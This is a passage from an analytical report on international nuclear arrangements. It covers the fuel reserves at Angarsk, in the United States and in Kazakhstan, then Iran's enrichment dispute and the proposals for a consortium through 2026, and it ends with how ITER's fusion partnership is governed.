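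The IAEA group expected recipients to renounce enrichment and reprocessing plants, at least while a supply contract lasted. It also expected them to accept the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access so that they can look for undeclared plants.

The group also considered a rule that would allow enrichment only in multinational plants, but thought it unlikely to be adopted soon. Article IV of the NPT lets members choose their own fuel cycle for peaceful purposes, so the rule would have changed the treaty's bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons would probably accept it only if it applied to all countries and the nuclear-weapon states had taken further steps to disarm.

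### Three reserves

Russia keeps its reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, on the site of an enrichment center with some foreign shareholders. The director general of the IAEA and the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, signed the agreement on March 29, 2010. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organization that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, says the reserve began operating on December 1 of that year. It holds 120 tonnes of LEU, enough for two full loads of a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor. The IAEA valued the reserve at about $250 million. Russia pays for storage and safeguards.

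The IAEA's director general decides whether to release uranium from Angarsk. According to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*, the buyer would pay in advance, and ownership would pass to the IAEA at the port of St. Petersburg and then immediately to the buyer. Russian officials have no formal say in the decision, but the uranium is on Russian soil, so the buyer has to trust them to ship it.

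The American Assured Fuel Supply grew out of a 2005 promise by Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman to set aside 17.4 tonnes of surplus HEU and dilute it to LEU for foreign countries with good nonproliferation records (U.S. Department of Energy, 2011). The department expected to produce about 290 tonnes of LEU by 2012, keep about 230 tonnes as the reserve, and use the rest to pay for the work. The United States announced the reserve in August 2011, and the department published the requirements for applicants two years later (U.S. Department of Energy, 2013). Turning HEU into reactor fuel comes closer to Eisenhower's idea than buying LEU on the market, but the United States alone administers the reserve.

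The IAEA LEU Bank in Kazakhstan is the only reserve that an international body owns. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *IAEA Board Agrees to Create International Nuclear Fuel Bank* recounts that its funding began in September 2006, when NTI and the investor Warren Buffett pledged $50 million on the condition that others gave $100 million and the IAEA took the steps to set up the reserve. The United States gave about $49.5 million, the European Union pledged up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates promised $10 million each, and Norway promised $5 million. Kuwait's pledge completed the sum in March 2009, but the IAEA Board did not approve the bank until December 3, 2010. NTI had to extend its original two-year deadline three times.

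Kazakhstan, the only country that had offered to host the bank, signed the host agreement in August 2015. The storage building opened two years later at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the east of the country. Shipments in October and December 2019 brought the stock to 90 tonnes. The IAEA says this is typically enough for one full load of a 1,000-megawatt reactor or three of its periodic reloads.

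If enriched further, the 90-tonne stock could yield more than 100 significant quantities of HEU. But Kazakhstan has no enrichment plant, so seizing the stock would not by itself bring the country near a bomb. Kazakhstan's reputation as a host has also grown. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reported in June 2026 that people had mentioned the country as a possible place to store Iran's enriched uranium, though the bank is not legally equipped to take HEU.

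### How a country would buy from the IAEA bank

The IAEA calls the bank a mechanism of last resort and sets out these steps:

1. A member state asks for LEU because exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant. It must have been unable to get LEU on the market, from another government or by any other means.
2. The director general checks the state's safeguards record. The state needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA's latest safeguards report must have found no diversion of declared material, and the Board must not be considering any safeguards issue about the state.
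3. The director general decides whether the state qualifies and keeps the Board informed.
4. The state signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank.
5. The Ulba plant sends the cylinders by train to a facility that can convert the LEU into fuel. The buyer may use it only in a power reactor, and may not enrich, reprocess or re-export it unless the IAEA agrees.

A single official applying published criteria is harder to pressure than a board of governments. But the Board could still disqualify an applicant by taking up a safeguards issue involving that applicant.

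The criteria exclude some countries that have good reason to expect a cutoff. Iran did not qualify in 2010 because of doubts about its program, and its envoy called the bank "a new problem", according to an Associated Press report carried by Fox News. India did not qualify either, because it had placed only some of its reactors under safeguards. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* cites an American official who said the bank was too small for India's needs anyway.

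The bank also covers only part of the supply chain. It stores uranium hexafluoride, so a buyer still needs a company to make the fuel, and that company's government might forbid the work. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so shipments also need routes through other countries. *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان*, in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, mentions transit agreements with Russia in 2015 and China in 2017. Russia also enriched the uranium in the December 2019 shipment, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium*. A country in a dispute with Moscow might therefore find the bank less independent than its ownership suggests.

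No country appears to have drawn on the IAEA bank. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* cites the host plant's statement that nobody had requested the uranium since December 2019. Vologodskaya (2026), in *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений*, reported that the bank still held 90 tonnes in 60 cylinders that January, and that specialists had retested all the cylinders in 2023 and 2024. It is harder to tell whether anyone has used the Russian and American reserves, because most published accounts of them come from their first years.

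No country has used the bank, so nobody has tested whether the uranium would arrive during a crisis. This does not show that the bank has failed, because the IAEA expected it to receive few requests.

### The dispute over Article IV

Many countries in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, suspected that guaranteed fuel would permanently divide countries allowed to enrich from those obliged to buy. They cited the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy affirmed in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Exporters had already restricted sales of nuclear equipment that the treaty encouraged them to share, and the nuclear-weapon states had been slow to disarm. A new restriction on countries without weapons would have made the treaty's bargain more unequal.

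The suspicion was reasonable, since the 2005 expert group had expected recipients to renounce enrichment. Some governments even objected to calling the technology "sensitive", a word they saw as a pretext for withholding it. The IAEA's staff replied that the Board itself had classed enrichment and reprocessing as sensitive when it set rules for technical assistance.

The Board usually decides by consensus, but it put Russia's plan to a vote on November 27, 2009, and approved it by 23 votes to eight, with three abstentions. A diplomat told Horner that the countries withholding support feared the plan could "erode their Article 4 rights", even though the resolution stated that it would not affect those rights. Some countries reportedly also thought they had been given too little time.

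The sponsors of the IAEA bank therefore conceded in their plan that countries did not have to give up enrichment to have the right to buy from the bank, and that members could still build or expand their own plants. In December 2010, 28 countries voted for the plan, none voted against and six abstained.

The vote lists that Horner published show that none of the eight opponents of the Russian plan voted for the IAEA bank, so the result did not come from opponents becoming supporters.

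| Voted against Angarsk in 2009 | Position on the IAEA bank in 2010 |
|---|---|
| Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, Venezuela | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Absent |
| Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia | No longer on the Board |

The concession may have persuaded four opponents to abstain, but American lobbying and changes in the Board's membership also helped. Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan had their own enrichment programs to protect. India, which had abstained in 2009, voted yes, saying it hoped to take part as a supplier. Supporters had different aims. An American official said that nonproliferation mattered most to the United States, while some other governments saw the bank as an insurance policy.

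### Restraint without a promise

A country can now qualify for the IAEA bank and still build an enrichment plant. Mehr News Agency's *ایجاد بانک اورانیوم توسط آژانس بین المللی انرژی اتمی* reports that Anton Khlopkov, who heads a research center on energy and security in Moscow, said the bank gives newcomers an incentive not to build enrichment plants but cannot guarantee that they won't.

Supporters reply that the bank removes an excuse for enriching uranium. According to Al Bayan, Ernest Moniz, a former American energy secretary, argues that the bank makes it harder for countries to justify paying for an expensive enrichment plant, since a reserve can supply the fuel. If a country can't justify its plant, its rivals have more reason to suspect its motives. But an unjustified plant is a much weaker warning sign than the "red light" in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, because the plant itself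 remains legal.

A government can also give respectable reasons for wanting its own enrichment. The 2005 group listed several, including prestige, benefits for other industries and the chance to sell enrichment abroad. A country with several reactors could add that one load of fuel would not keep them all running for long.

A promise to renounce enrichment, if required only of countries that took uranium from the IAEA bank, would so far have bound nobody, because apparently no country has taken any. If the promise had been required in advance, countries with no plans to enrich might have joined, but those that had enrichment plants or planned to build them would probably have stayed out. Governments seeking weapons would have been even harder to restrain this way. The expert group noted that most countries that wanted bombs had set up dedicated weapons programs.

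Promises from countries with no plans to enrich would still have had some value. Corey Hinderstein of NTI thought most countries expanding nuclear power were unlikely to want their own enrichment plants, for economic, political and technological reasons (quoted in RFE/RL 2010). But she also told Horner that a future government could misuse technology its predecessors had acquired peacefully. The concession gave up the chance that a promise made while a country had no interest in enrichment would constrain a later government that did.

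The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment in its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, which gave it access to American nuclear technology. It also helped pay for the IAEA bank, but the bank did not yet exist when the country made this promise. A fuel reserve can make such a promise easier to keep, but a single reactor load is a small reward for giving up enrichment.

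## Iran: an approved enrichment program and proposals for a shared one

Unlike the United Arab Emirates, Iran has refused to renounce enrichment. Its rivals fought its program with sanctions and sabotage, permitted it within limits in 2015, and bombed it in 2025 and 2026. This is the closest precedent for what proponents of MAIM have in mind. The 2015 deal made this an approved program, since Iran owned and ran the plants and the UN Security Council endorsed the deal. Governments have also discussed replacing it with a shared program, but they have never agreed on where to put the plant.

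### From a secret plant to a permitted one

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran had bought centrifuge designs from A. Q. Khan's network without telling the IAEA. It suspended enrichment during talks with Britain, France and Germany, then resumed in early 2006. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, which demanded that July that it stop enriching and imposed sanctions in December. Iran kept building, and in 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed another plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow.

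By then a computer worm called Stuxnet was sabotaging the centrifuges. It took over the controllers that set their speed, drove the rotors too fast or too slow, and played back normal readings to the operators. Outside specialists estimate that it broke about 1,000 machines at Natanz in 2009 and early 2010. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted it. Attackers also killed four Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2012, and Iran blamed Israel. The program continued despite the attacks, and by 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly twice as many as before Stuxnet.

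On July 14, 2015, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States (IAEA, 2025). For 15 years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride (about 203 kg of uranium). For ten years, it could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type and all at Natanz. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia and took some 13,000 centrifuges out of service. American officials estimated that breakout would now take about a year, up from two or three months. Inspectors could also monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts, which would have made it harder for Iran to equip a secret plant.

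The Security Council endorsed the deal six days later in Resolution 2231. Under its terms (reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), the earlier resolutions against Iran would end once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed steps. The IAEA confirmed this in January 2016. The Council, which had previously demanded that Iran stop enriching, now accepted limited enrichment under inspection, but added that the deal set no precedent for other countries.

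The Council also made the permission easy to revoke, through a procedure diplomats call "snapback". If any party to the deal complained that Iran had seriously broken its terms, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Resolution 2231 thus reversed the effect of the veto, which Baruch had wanted to remove, so that neither Russia nor China could protect Iran from the return of sanctions.

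### Breakdown and war

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on May 8, 2018, and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began exceeding them in July 2019. In July 2020, an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly building at Natanz. Attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist, that November, and another explosion cut the power at Natanz in April 2021. Iran blamed Israel for all three.

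After each of the later attacks, Iran took steps that gave its rivals more to worry about. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law that led the government to stop applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. Since then, inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make centrifuge parts, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Days after the blackout, Iran began enriching to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

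On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, almost 49 times the 2015 limit. This included 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three operating enrichment plants, but the 60% material probably survived, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* explains.

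Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure in August 2025, and the old UN resolutions came back into force at the end of September. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press report, their reasons were that Iran had not entered direct talks with the United States, resumed full cooperation with the IAEA or accounted for its uranium enriched to 60%. Iran declared the 2015 deal over in October. Russia and China rejected the return of UN sanctions.

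The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, two days after a round of American-Iranian talks in Geneva. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June did not end the conflict. On September 9, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto new measures in the Council, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely.

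As of early December 2026, nobody outside Iran can say for certain where the uranium is. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes a November 13 report in which the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. Inspectors have visited the Bushehr power reactor but none of the bombed sites. They have also never seen a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared on June 12, 2025. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that they had planned to visit the plant on June 13, the day the bombing began, and that the agency still does not know exactly where it is.

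Iranian officials have said that the damage has stopped the country's uranium enrichment, but the IAEA cannot verify this. On December 1, The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reported that talks with Washington remain deadlocked, largely over the Strait of Hormuz and an American naval blockade.

### Did approval protect the program?

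The record allows a rough comparison of attacks before, during and after the deal. It covers only attacks that became public, so some sabotage may be missing.

| Period | Legal position | Known attacks on the program | What else was different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to late 2013 | Security Council demands a halt | Stuxnet, killings of scientists, Israeli threats to bomb | Program growing, secret plant found at Fordow |
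| Late 2013 to 2015 | Demand still stands, but negotiators accept limited enrichment | No confirmed destructive attack | Talks under way, Iran freezes much of its work |
| January 2016 to May 2018 | Council endorses limited enrichment | No confirmed destructive attack; Israel steals documents | Small stock, close inspection, American support for the deal |
| May 2018 to September 2025 | Endorsement stands, but the United States has left and Iran breaks the limits from 2019 | Explosions, a killing, the strikes of June 2025 | 60% enrichment, less inspection, weaker Iranian defenses |
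| Since September 2025 | Demand for a halt restored, though Iran, Russia and China dispute it | Attacks during the 2026 war, threats of more | Regional war, no inspectors at the bombed sites |

The lull in attacks under the deal began before the deal was approved, so approval may not explain it. The last known killing of a scientist in the first campaign took place in January 2012, almost two years before Iran accepted interim limits and more than three years before Resolution 2231. A government may hold back from sabotage simply because it or its ally is negotiating.

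Approval also came with limits, which gave Iran's rivals about a year's warning instead of two or three months, so they had less reason to strike at once. The most useful evidence comes from the year after May 2018, when the United States had left the deal and was trying to cripple Iran's economy. Iran still obeyed the limits, and nobody is known to have attacked its plants. The explosions began only after Iran had broken the limits. A year is short, and saboteurs need time to prepare, but the pattern fits the idea that the limits protected the program more than American goodwill did.

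The Security Council's legal endorsement did little by itself to protect Iran's enrichment program. Resolution 2231 was still in force when an explosion hit Natanz in 2020 and when the site was bombed in 2025. Iran could hardly claim the resolution's protection for enriching uranium to 60%, since the Council had endorsed enrichment only to 3.67%. But the United States had abandoned the terms first, and the resolution gave Iran no practical remedy.

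Another legal protection failed. IAEA members had declared in 1985 and 1990 that any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear plant violates the UN Charter. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, reminded them of this on the day Israel attacked. Israel and the United States did not regard the plants as peaceful.

Israel had never accepted the deal. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called it a historic mistake on the day it was announced and said that Israel would not be bound by it. He objected that Iran would keep its centrifuges and knowledge and could lawfully expand the program once the limits expired. Israel probably felt more threatened than any state that had a say in the deal, but it took no part in the negotiations and had no vote on the Security Council or seat on the commission that supervised the deal.

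Israel's restraint from 2016 to 2018 therefore does not show that it considered the program permissible. Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse in January 2018 and took an archive of documents on Iran's past weapons work, which Netanyahu used to argue that the United States should leave the deal. An attack on the plants in those years would have wrecked an agreement that Israel's main ally had signed, and American opposition probably restrained Israel more than the UN resolution did.

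The means to attack Iran changed along with the motives. Fassihi, Sanger and Swan report in *U.S. proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* that by mid-2025 Israel was citing Iran's damaged air defenses and the weakness of its allies Hamas and Hezbollah as reasons to strike. A stronger Iran might have escaped attack in 2025 with the same program and the same legal position.

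Iran's Bushehr power reactor is weak evidence that foreign participation protects a plant. Russia built the reactor, supplies its fuel and takes the spent fuel back. The attacks of June 2025 did not affect it. In 2026 Iran reported four attacks on the site, but the IAEA identified damage only to a structure about 350 meters from the reactor, and its inspectors were able to work at the site that June. Russian involvement may have helped, because Russians work at the site and Iran has little opportunity to divert the fuel. But the limited damage may also have other explanations, since bombing a working reactor could spread radiation across the Gulf, and Israel worries far less about a power reactor supplied from abroad than about an enrichment plant.

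The inspections themselves are now part of the dispute. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the IAEA's findings as legal cover for military action. Israel attacked a day after the board's finding of June 12, 2025, although it had been preparing for months. The State Department has since offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, and Iranian officials say the reward could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi has promised to protect confidential information.

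The attacks also left the attackers able to see much less of Iran's nuclear program. The Business Times reported that the IAEA was inspecting Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025. Sky News Arabia reported that in late November 2026, Trump threatened to hit a site called Pickaxe Mountain if he took any further action, but said Washington had seen no real activity there. Iran told the IAEA that talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead while the American president was threatening its nuclear plants.

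### Proposals for a shared plant

The proposals to make enrichment multinational are nearly as old as the dispute.

| Proposal | Where the plant would stand | Who would run it | Who would hold the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2005 | Iran | Iran, with foreign partners | Iran |
| Russia, 2005–06 | Russia | A Russian-Iranian joint venture | Russia |
| Forden and Thomson, 2006–07 | Iran | A company owned by several governments, including Iran's | Foreign suppliers, on black-box terms |
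| Iranian version of a regional consortium, 2025 | Iran | Iran and its neighbors | Iran, which offered to share knowledge |
| American version of a regional consortium, 2025 | Eventually outside Iran | A group of regional countries | Not settled in public |

President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad made the first offer at the UN General Assembly in September 2005, when he invited foreign companies and governments to join Iran's enrichment program as partners. He presented this as a way to build confidence. Partners with staff at Natanz would have seen more than visiting inspectors could. But Iran would have kept the site and the machines, and nothing in the offer prevented it from expelling the foreigners later. Iran would also have gained something close to international consent to enrichment while the Europeans were demanding that it stop. No government accepted.

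Russia proposed the reverse a few months later. Iran would own part of an enrichment venture in Russia, Russia would keep the technology, and the fuel would go to Iranian reactors. The Western powers were willing to accept the plan. Iran was interested only if it could also keep enriching at home, which the plan was meant to prevent. The talks failed in early 2006.

Geoffrey Forden, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and John Thomson, a former British ambassador to the United Nations, tried to design an enrichment plant in Iran that Iran could not easily misuse. Under their proposal, a group of governments, including Iran's and several European ones, would form a partnership and own the enrichment company together. Iran would do all its enrichment through this partnership. A multinational staff would run the plant around the clock, and modern foreign centrifuges would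 gradually replace the Iranian ones, on black-box terms like Urenco's in New Mexico. Forden and Thomson also suggested devices to disable the centrifuges if Iran seized them.

Their design protects against seizure better than Urenco's treaty does, since a host that took the hall might be left with broken centrifuges. It protects less well against a secret plant, because Iranian engineers already knew how to build the older type of centrifuge and could in principle do so again covertly. They argued that foreign staff living in Iran would have a better chance of noticing than inspectors who came and went. Governments would have had to trust that argument, and in 2007 the American government was still refusing to negotiate until Iran suspended enrichment.

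The idea returned in the talks of spring 2025. Shafaq News' *Iran's nuclear consortium idea* relays a *New York Times* report that Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi had proposed a regional consortium. Iran would enrich uranium to 3.67% and export it to Arab countries, and American inspectors would take part. The arrangement would have no expiry date, which addressed one of Israel's main objections to the 2015 deal.

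An Iranian source told the *Tehran Times* that the idea for the consortium came from others, and that Iran would not trade its own enrichment for foreign fuel. The source added that Iran was happy to share its knowledge with its neighbors, according to Ynetnews' *Iran open to regional nuclear consortium, but will maintain own uranium enrichment*. If Iran had shared that knowledge, the consortium might have reassured Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates about Iran while giving them a technology that could alarm everyone else.

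The American version, which Iran received at the end of May 2025, used the same word for a different plan. The United States would help Iran obtain power reactors and would negotiate the construction of enrichment plants run jointly by regional countries. Fassihi and colleagues report that members might include the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Iran could enrich at low levels at first, but would have to stop all enrichment at home once it began receiving any of the benefits. Israel attacked Iran less than two weeks later, before Iran and the United States had agreed on anything.

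In February 2026, days before the war began, Iran returned to the idea of a consortium. Four Iranian officials described a plan to suspend most nuclear work for three to five years, dilute the most enriched uranium in stages and then join a regional consortium, according to i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*. Iran would still enrich uranium to 1.5% for medical research. American negotiators wanted Iran to dismantle Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan permanently and hand over its enriched uranium.

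### Why the location was the sticking point

The country hosting a shared plant would keep the centrifuges if the partnership collapsed, so the other partners would have to rely on the host's promises, whether the plant was in Iran or abroad.

Iranian officials claim a right to enrich under Article IV of the NPT, and after Eurodif they do not want to depend on a foreign plant. "We do not need anyone's permission to enrich uranium," Araghchi said in June 2025. Iran has also endured years of sanctions over its program, and a government that gave it up would have to justify that hardship. Iran's rivals suspect that it also wants to keep the option of building a bomb. The 60% uranium supports that suspicion, since Iran has no reactor that needs such fuel. Iranian officials now say they need the material to develop nuclear-powered ships and submarines, according to the Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório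 da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026).

American governments have differed over whether to accept uranium enrichment in Iran. Barack Obama's accepted limited enrichment there because it judged that insisting on none would produce no agreement and leave the program unlimited. Trump's has usually insisted on none, reasoning that any working plant preserves the machines and skills for breakout. Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) reports that its position was no longer clear by October 2026. In November the Saudi channel Al Arabiya, citing unnamed sources, claimed that Washington had agreed to enrichment of up to 3.67% on Iranian soil (Weiss, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, 2026). If the claim is right, the Americans have moved back toward the terms they abandoned in 2018, with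 the plants under Iranian control.

Israel objects not only to the plant's location but to leaving Iran with any means of making a bomb. A plant abroad would meet much of that concern if Iran also gave up its existing centrifuges and uranium. A shared plant in Iran might be worse for Israel in one respect than a purely Iranian one, because bombing it could kill Saudi or Emirati staff. Israel would then be much less free to act if it thought the partners had missed something. That risk could make foreign partners attractive to Iran, but it might also make those partners reluctant to send staff.

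The Europeans have been more flexible about where enrichment takes place than about inspection. In 2005 they offered Iran fuel and cooperation if it gave up enrichment. Ten years later they accepted enrichment at Natanz under close monitoring, and they tried to keep the deal alive after the United States left. In 2025 they complained about the missing uranium and the absence of inspectors. In September 2026 the European Union told the IAEA's board that no technical reason prevents inspectors from returning to every site.

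The bombing has made a compromise on location harder in some ways. Rivals attacked Iranian plants that were under IAEA safeguards, and Iran may doubt that a foreign-run plant would supply it during the next conflict. Washington and Israel must now consider a stock of uranium that nobody has verified for more than a year. Iran could enrich it further in a small secret plant, whatever it agreed about a large shared one. In September 2026 Iran's negotiators proposed diluting the uranium enriched to 60% and sending it to a third country, according to The National's *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (2026). But by November Mohsen Rezaei, who heads the country's Supreme National Security Council, was saying that none of the stock would leave Iran.

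Mediators from Qatar are still carrying proposals between Tehran and Washington. A senior Iranian official told Reuters that Iran sent a nuclear proposal through them in November but would discuss it only after Washington met seven demands, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future*. Israel National News' *Iran may resume nuclear negotiations* reports that senior figures in Tehran have also discussed leaving the NPT. Leaving would end Iran's treaty obligation to accept inspectors.

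## ITER: joint fusion research among rivals

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building together in southern France. Like the proposed Iranian consortium, the project stalled over where to build. The ITER members settled their dispute in eighteen months by compensating the losing bidder. This was possible partly because a host that kept the reactor for itself would gain little military advantage.

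### What the reactor is for

Fusion joins light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones as ordinary reactors do. ITER will use two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, which combine into helium and release a fast neutron. The fuel must be hotter than the center of the sun, so magnets hold it away from the walls of a ring-shaped steel chamber. Engineers call this kind of machine a tokamak.

ITER is designed to produce about 500 megawatts of heat in pulses of about ten minutes, according to Fusion Power Associates' *U.S. Rejoins ITER Project* (2003). IFMIF-DONES's *Crossing the Fusion Borderline* puts the heating the fuel needs at 50 megawatts, so the output would be ten times the heat put in. But that ratio excludes the power used by the magnets, pumps and refrigeration. The host must supply up to 500 megawatts of electricity for short bursts and another 120 megawatts continuously.

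ITER will not generate electricity, which is the purpose of a later plant called DEMO (European Commission, *The ITER project*, 2019). When the United States rejoined the project, Bush expected commercial fusion by the middle of the century (*Statement on Joining the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor Collaboration*, 2003). Therefore, no member was giving up a lead that it could have used soon.

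### The link to weapons

Fusion research has military uses. A few grams of tritium make a fission bomb much more powerful, and IAEA safeguards do not cover tritium. But tritium is of little use to a state without a bomb, and the members with nuclear weapons had their own supplies.

The neutrons are a more general concern, because a state could use them to make plutonium from uranium. At 500 megawatts, ITER would release about 1.8 × 10²⁰ neutrons a second. If each one made an atom of plutonium, the machine would produce a significant quantity (8 kg) in about 32 hours at full power, or roughly 190 pulses. That figure is idealized, and someone would first have to rebuild the inside of the machine to hold uranium, with staff from seven members there to see it. A pure fusion plant doesn't need uranium, so finding any there would be a fairly clear warning, much like the "red light" in the Acheson-Lilienthal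 Report.

The treaty that governs ITER addresses the risk of weapons use in general terms, which are much less strict than those Urenco's partners needed for the centrifuge. Article 20, in the text attached to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), requires members to use whatever they make or receive under the agreement only for peaceful purposes and forbids them to pass it to anyone else for use in weapons. The article does not mention tritium or neutrons, and it creates no inspectors. It also leaves members free to use technology they developed independently, and does not oblige any member to break its own export controls.

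### From Geneva to Paris

Soviet and Western scientists had shared fusion results since the late 1950s. The ITER Organization's *40 years ago in Geneva* describes an earlier joint project, INTOR, whose teams met in Vienna two to four times a year but never reached the design phase.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev ended the long joint statement from their November 1985 Geneva summit with a call for the "widest practicable" cooperation on fusion. According to the ITER Organization, Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who had known Gorbachev since their student days, had helped put fusion on the agenda. Both leaders wanted to show that they could ease the Cold War, and cooperating on fusion let them do so without giving up anything they needed for security.

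A year later the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and Euratom agreed to design a reactor together, and work began in 1988 (ITER Organization's *History*). Russia later took the Soviet Union's place. The United States then left because of the cost, an estimated $10 billion (Physics Today's *US plans to rejoin ITER collaboration*). In 1998 Congress told the Department of Energy to end its participation once it had met its existing design commitment (Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*). Closing down the American work cost only $19.3 million (GAO's *Fusion Research* (1999)).

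The other members continued with a smaller design, which cut the projected cost to $5 billion. The United States returned in January 2003, expecting to pay about a tenth of the cost. China and South Korea joined that year, and India followed in December 2005. India had never signed the NPT, and most exporters still refused to sell it reactors, though the United States had begun trying to change that. India's admission suggests that the other members saw little military risk in sharing fusion research.

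By then the members had spent a year and a half arguing over two sites, Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in Japan. China and Russia backed the French site, while the United States and South Korea backed the Japanese one. The New York Times reported in March 2004 that this division matched the split over the Iraq war, and that France's prime minister had threatened to build the reactor alone. That November, EU ministers approved construction at Cadarache, and the EU said that if the six members could not agree, it would go ahead with whoever chose to join (*Barring ITER Site Consensus, Europe Will Forge Ahead*, Physics Today, 2005).

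Japan agreed in Moscow on June 28, 2005, to let Europe host ITER. An ITER team leader told Physics Today that Japan feared further delay would damage the whole program (*Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan*, 2005). In return, Japan got European help with fusion research at home, including the JT-60SA, a large tokamak that opened in 2023. The first director-general was also Japanese. Ministers signed the ITER agreement in Paris on November 21, 2006, and the ITER Organization came into being on October 24, 2007.

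### Votes, shares and inventions

Europe pays 45.6% of the construction cost, and the other six members pay about 9.1% each. Each member sends up to four representatives to a council. The council must be unanimous to choose the director-general, set the total budget, change the cost shares or admit a new member. Members try to settle most other questions by consensus, and if they fail, they hold a vote weighted by contribution. Europe, as host, must also agree to decisions on safety and licensing.

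Members can send staff and visiting researchers to ITER, so each can watch the work from inside. In June 2025, the ITER Organization (2025) reported that a Chinese-led consortium had just installed a major section of the reactor.

ITER's rules on sharing inventions are generous. If a member develops something new for ITER, the others get a free and irrevocable license to use it in publicly funded fusion research. That member must also offer them a license for commercial fusion, on terms no worse than it gives anyone else. These rights continue if a member leaves.

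Trade secrets are an exception. A company that builds a part must give the ITER Organization the know-how to run and repair it, but it only has to make its "best efforts" to license that know-how to other members or sell them the part. Much of the manufacturing know-how can therefore stay with the company that makes the part, which gives each member a reason to want some of the manufacturing.

### The price of sharing the parts

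Members contribute mostly in components. Each member has an agency that orders the parts, usually from domestic companies, and delivers them to France. *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, credits the project with giving Russia a superconductor industry. A new workshop in the Russian town of Glazov can make up to 30 tonnes of superconductors a year, according to Mosregtoday's *Россия остается в проекте ИТЭР, который должен дать энергию как у Солнца*.

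South Korea made four of the nine sections of ITER's central steel chamber and Europe made five, and workers in France have to weld them into a ring more than 19 meters across. In 2026 they finished three years of correcting the sections' edges so that they could be joined, Channel 24's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* reports. Cracks in cooling pipes had already forced them to lift one section back out of the pit, according to Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*.

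The treaty makes such problems harder to fix. If a member is late with a part, the council cannot give the order to another member without the consent of those concerned, and the director-general does not run the national agencies. A single owner could have ordered all nine sections from one factory. But this was also the first machine of its kind, and the pandemic slowed construction, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from dividing the work among the members.

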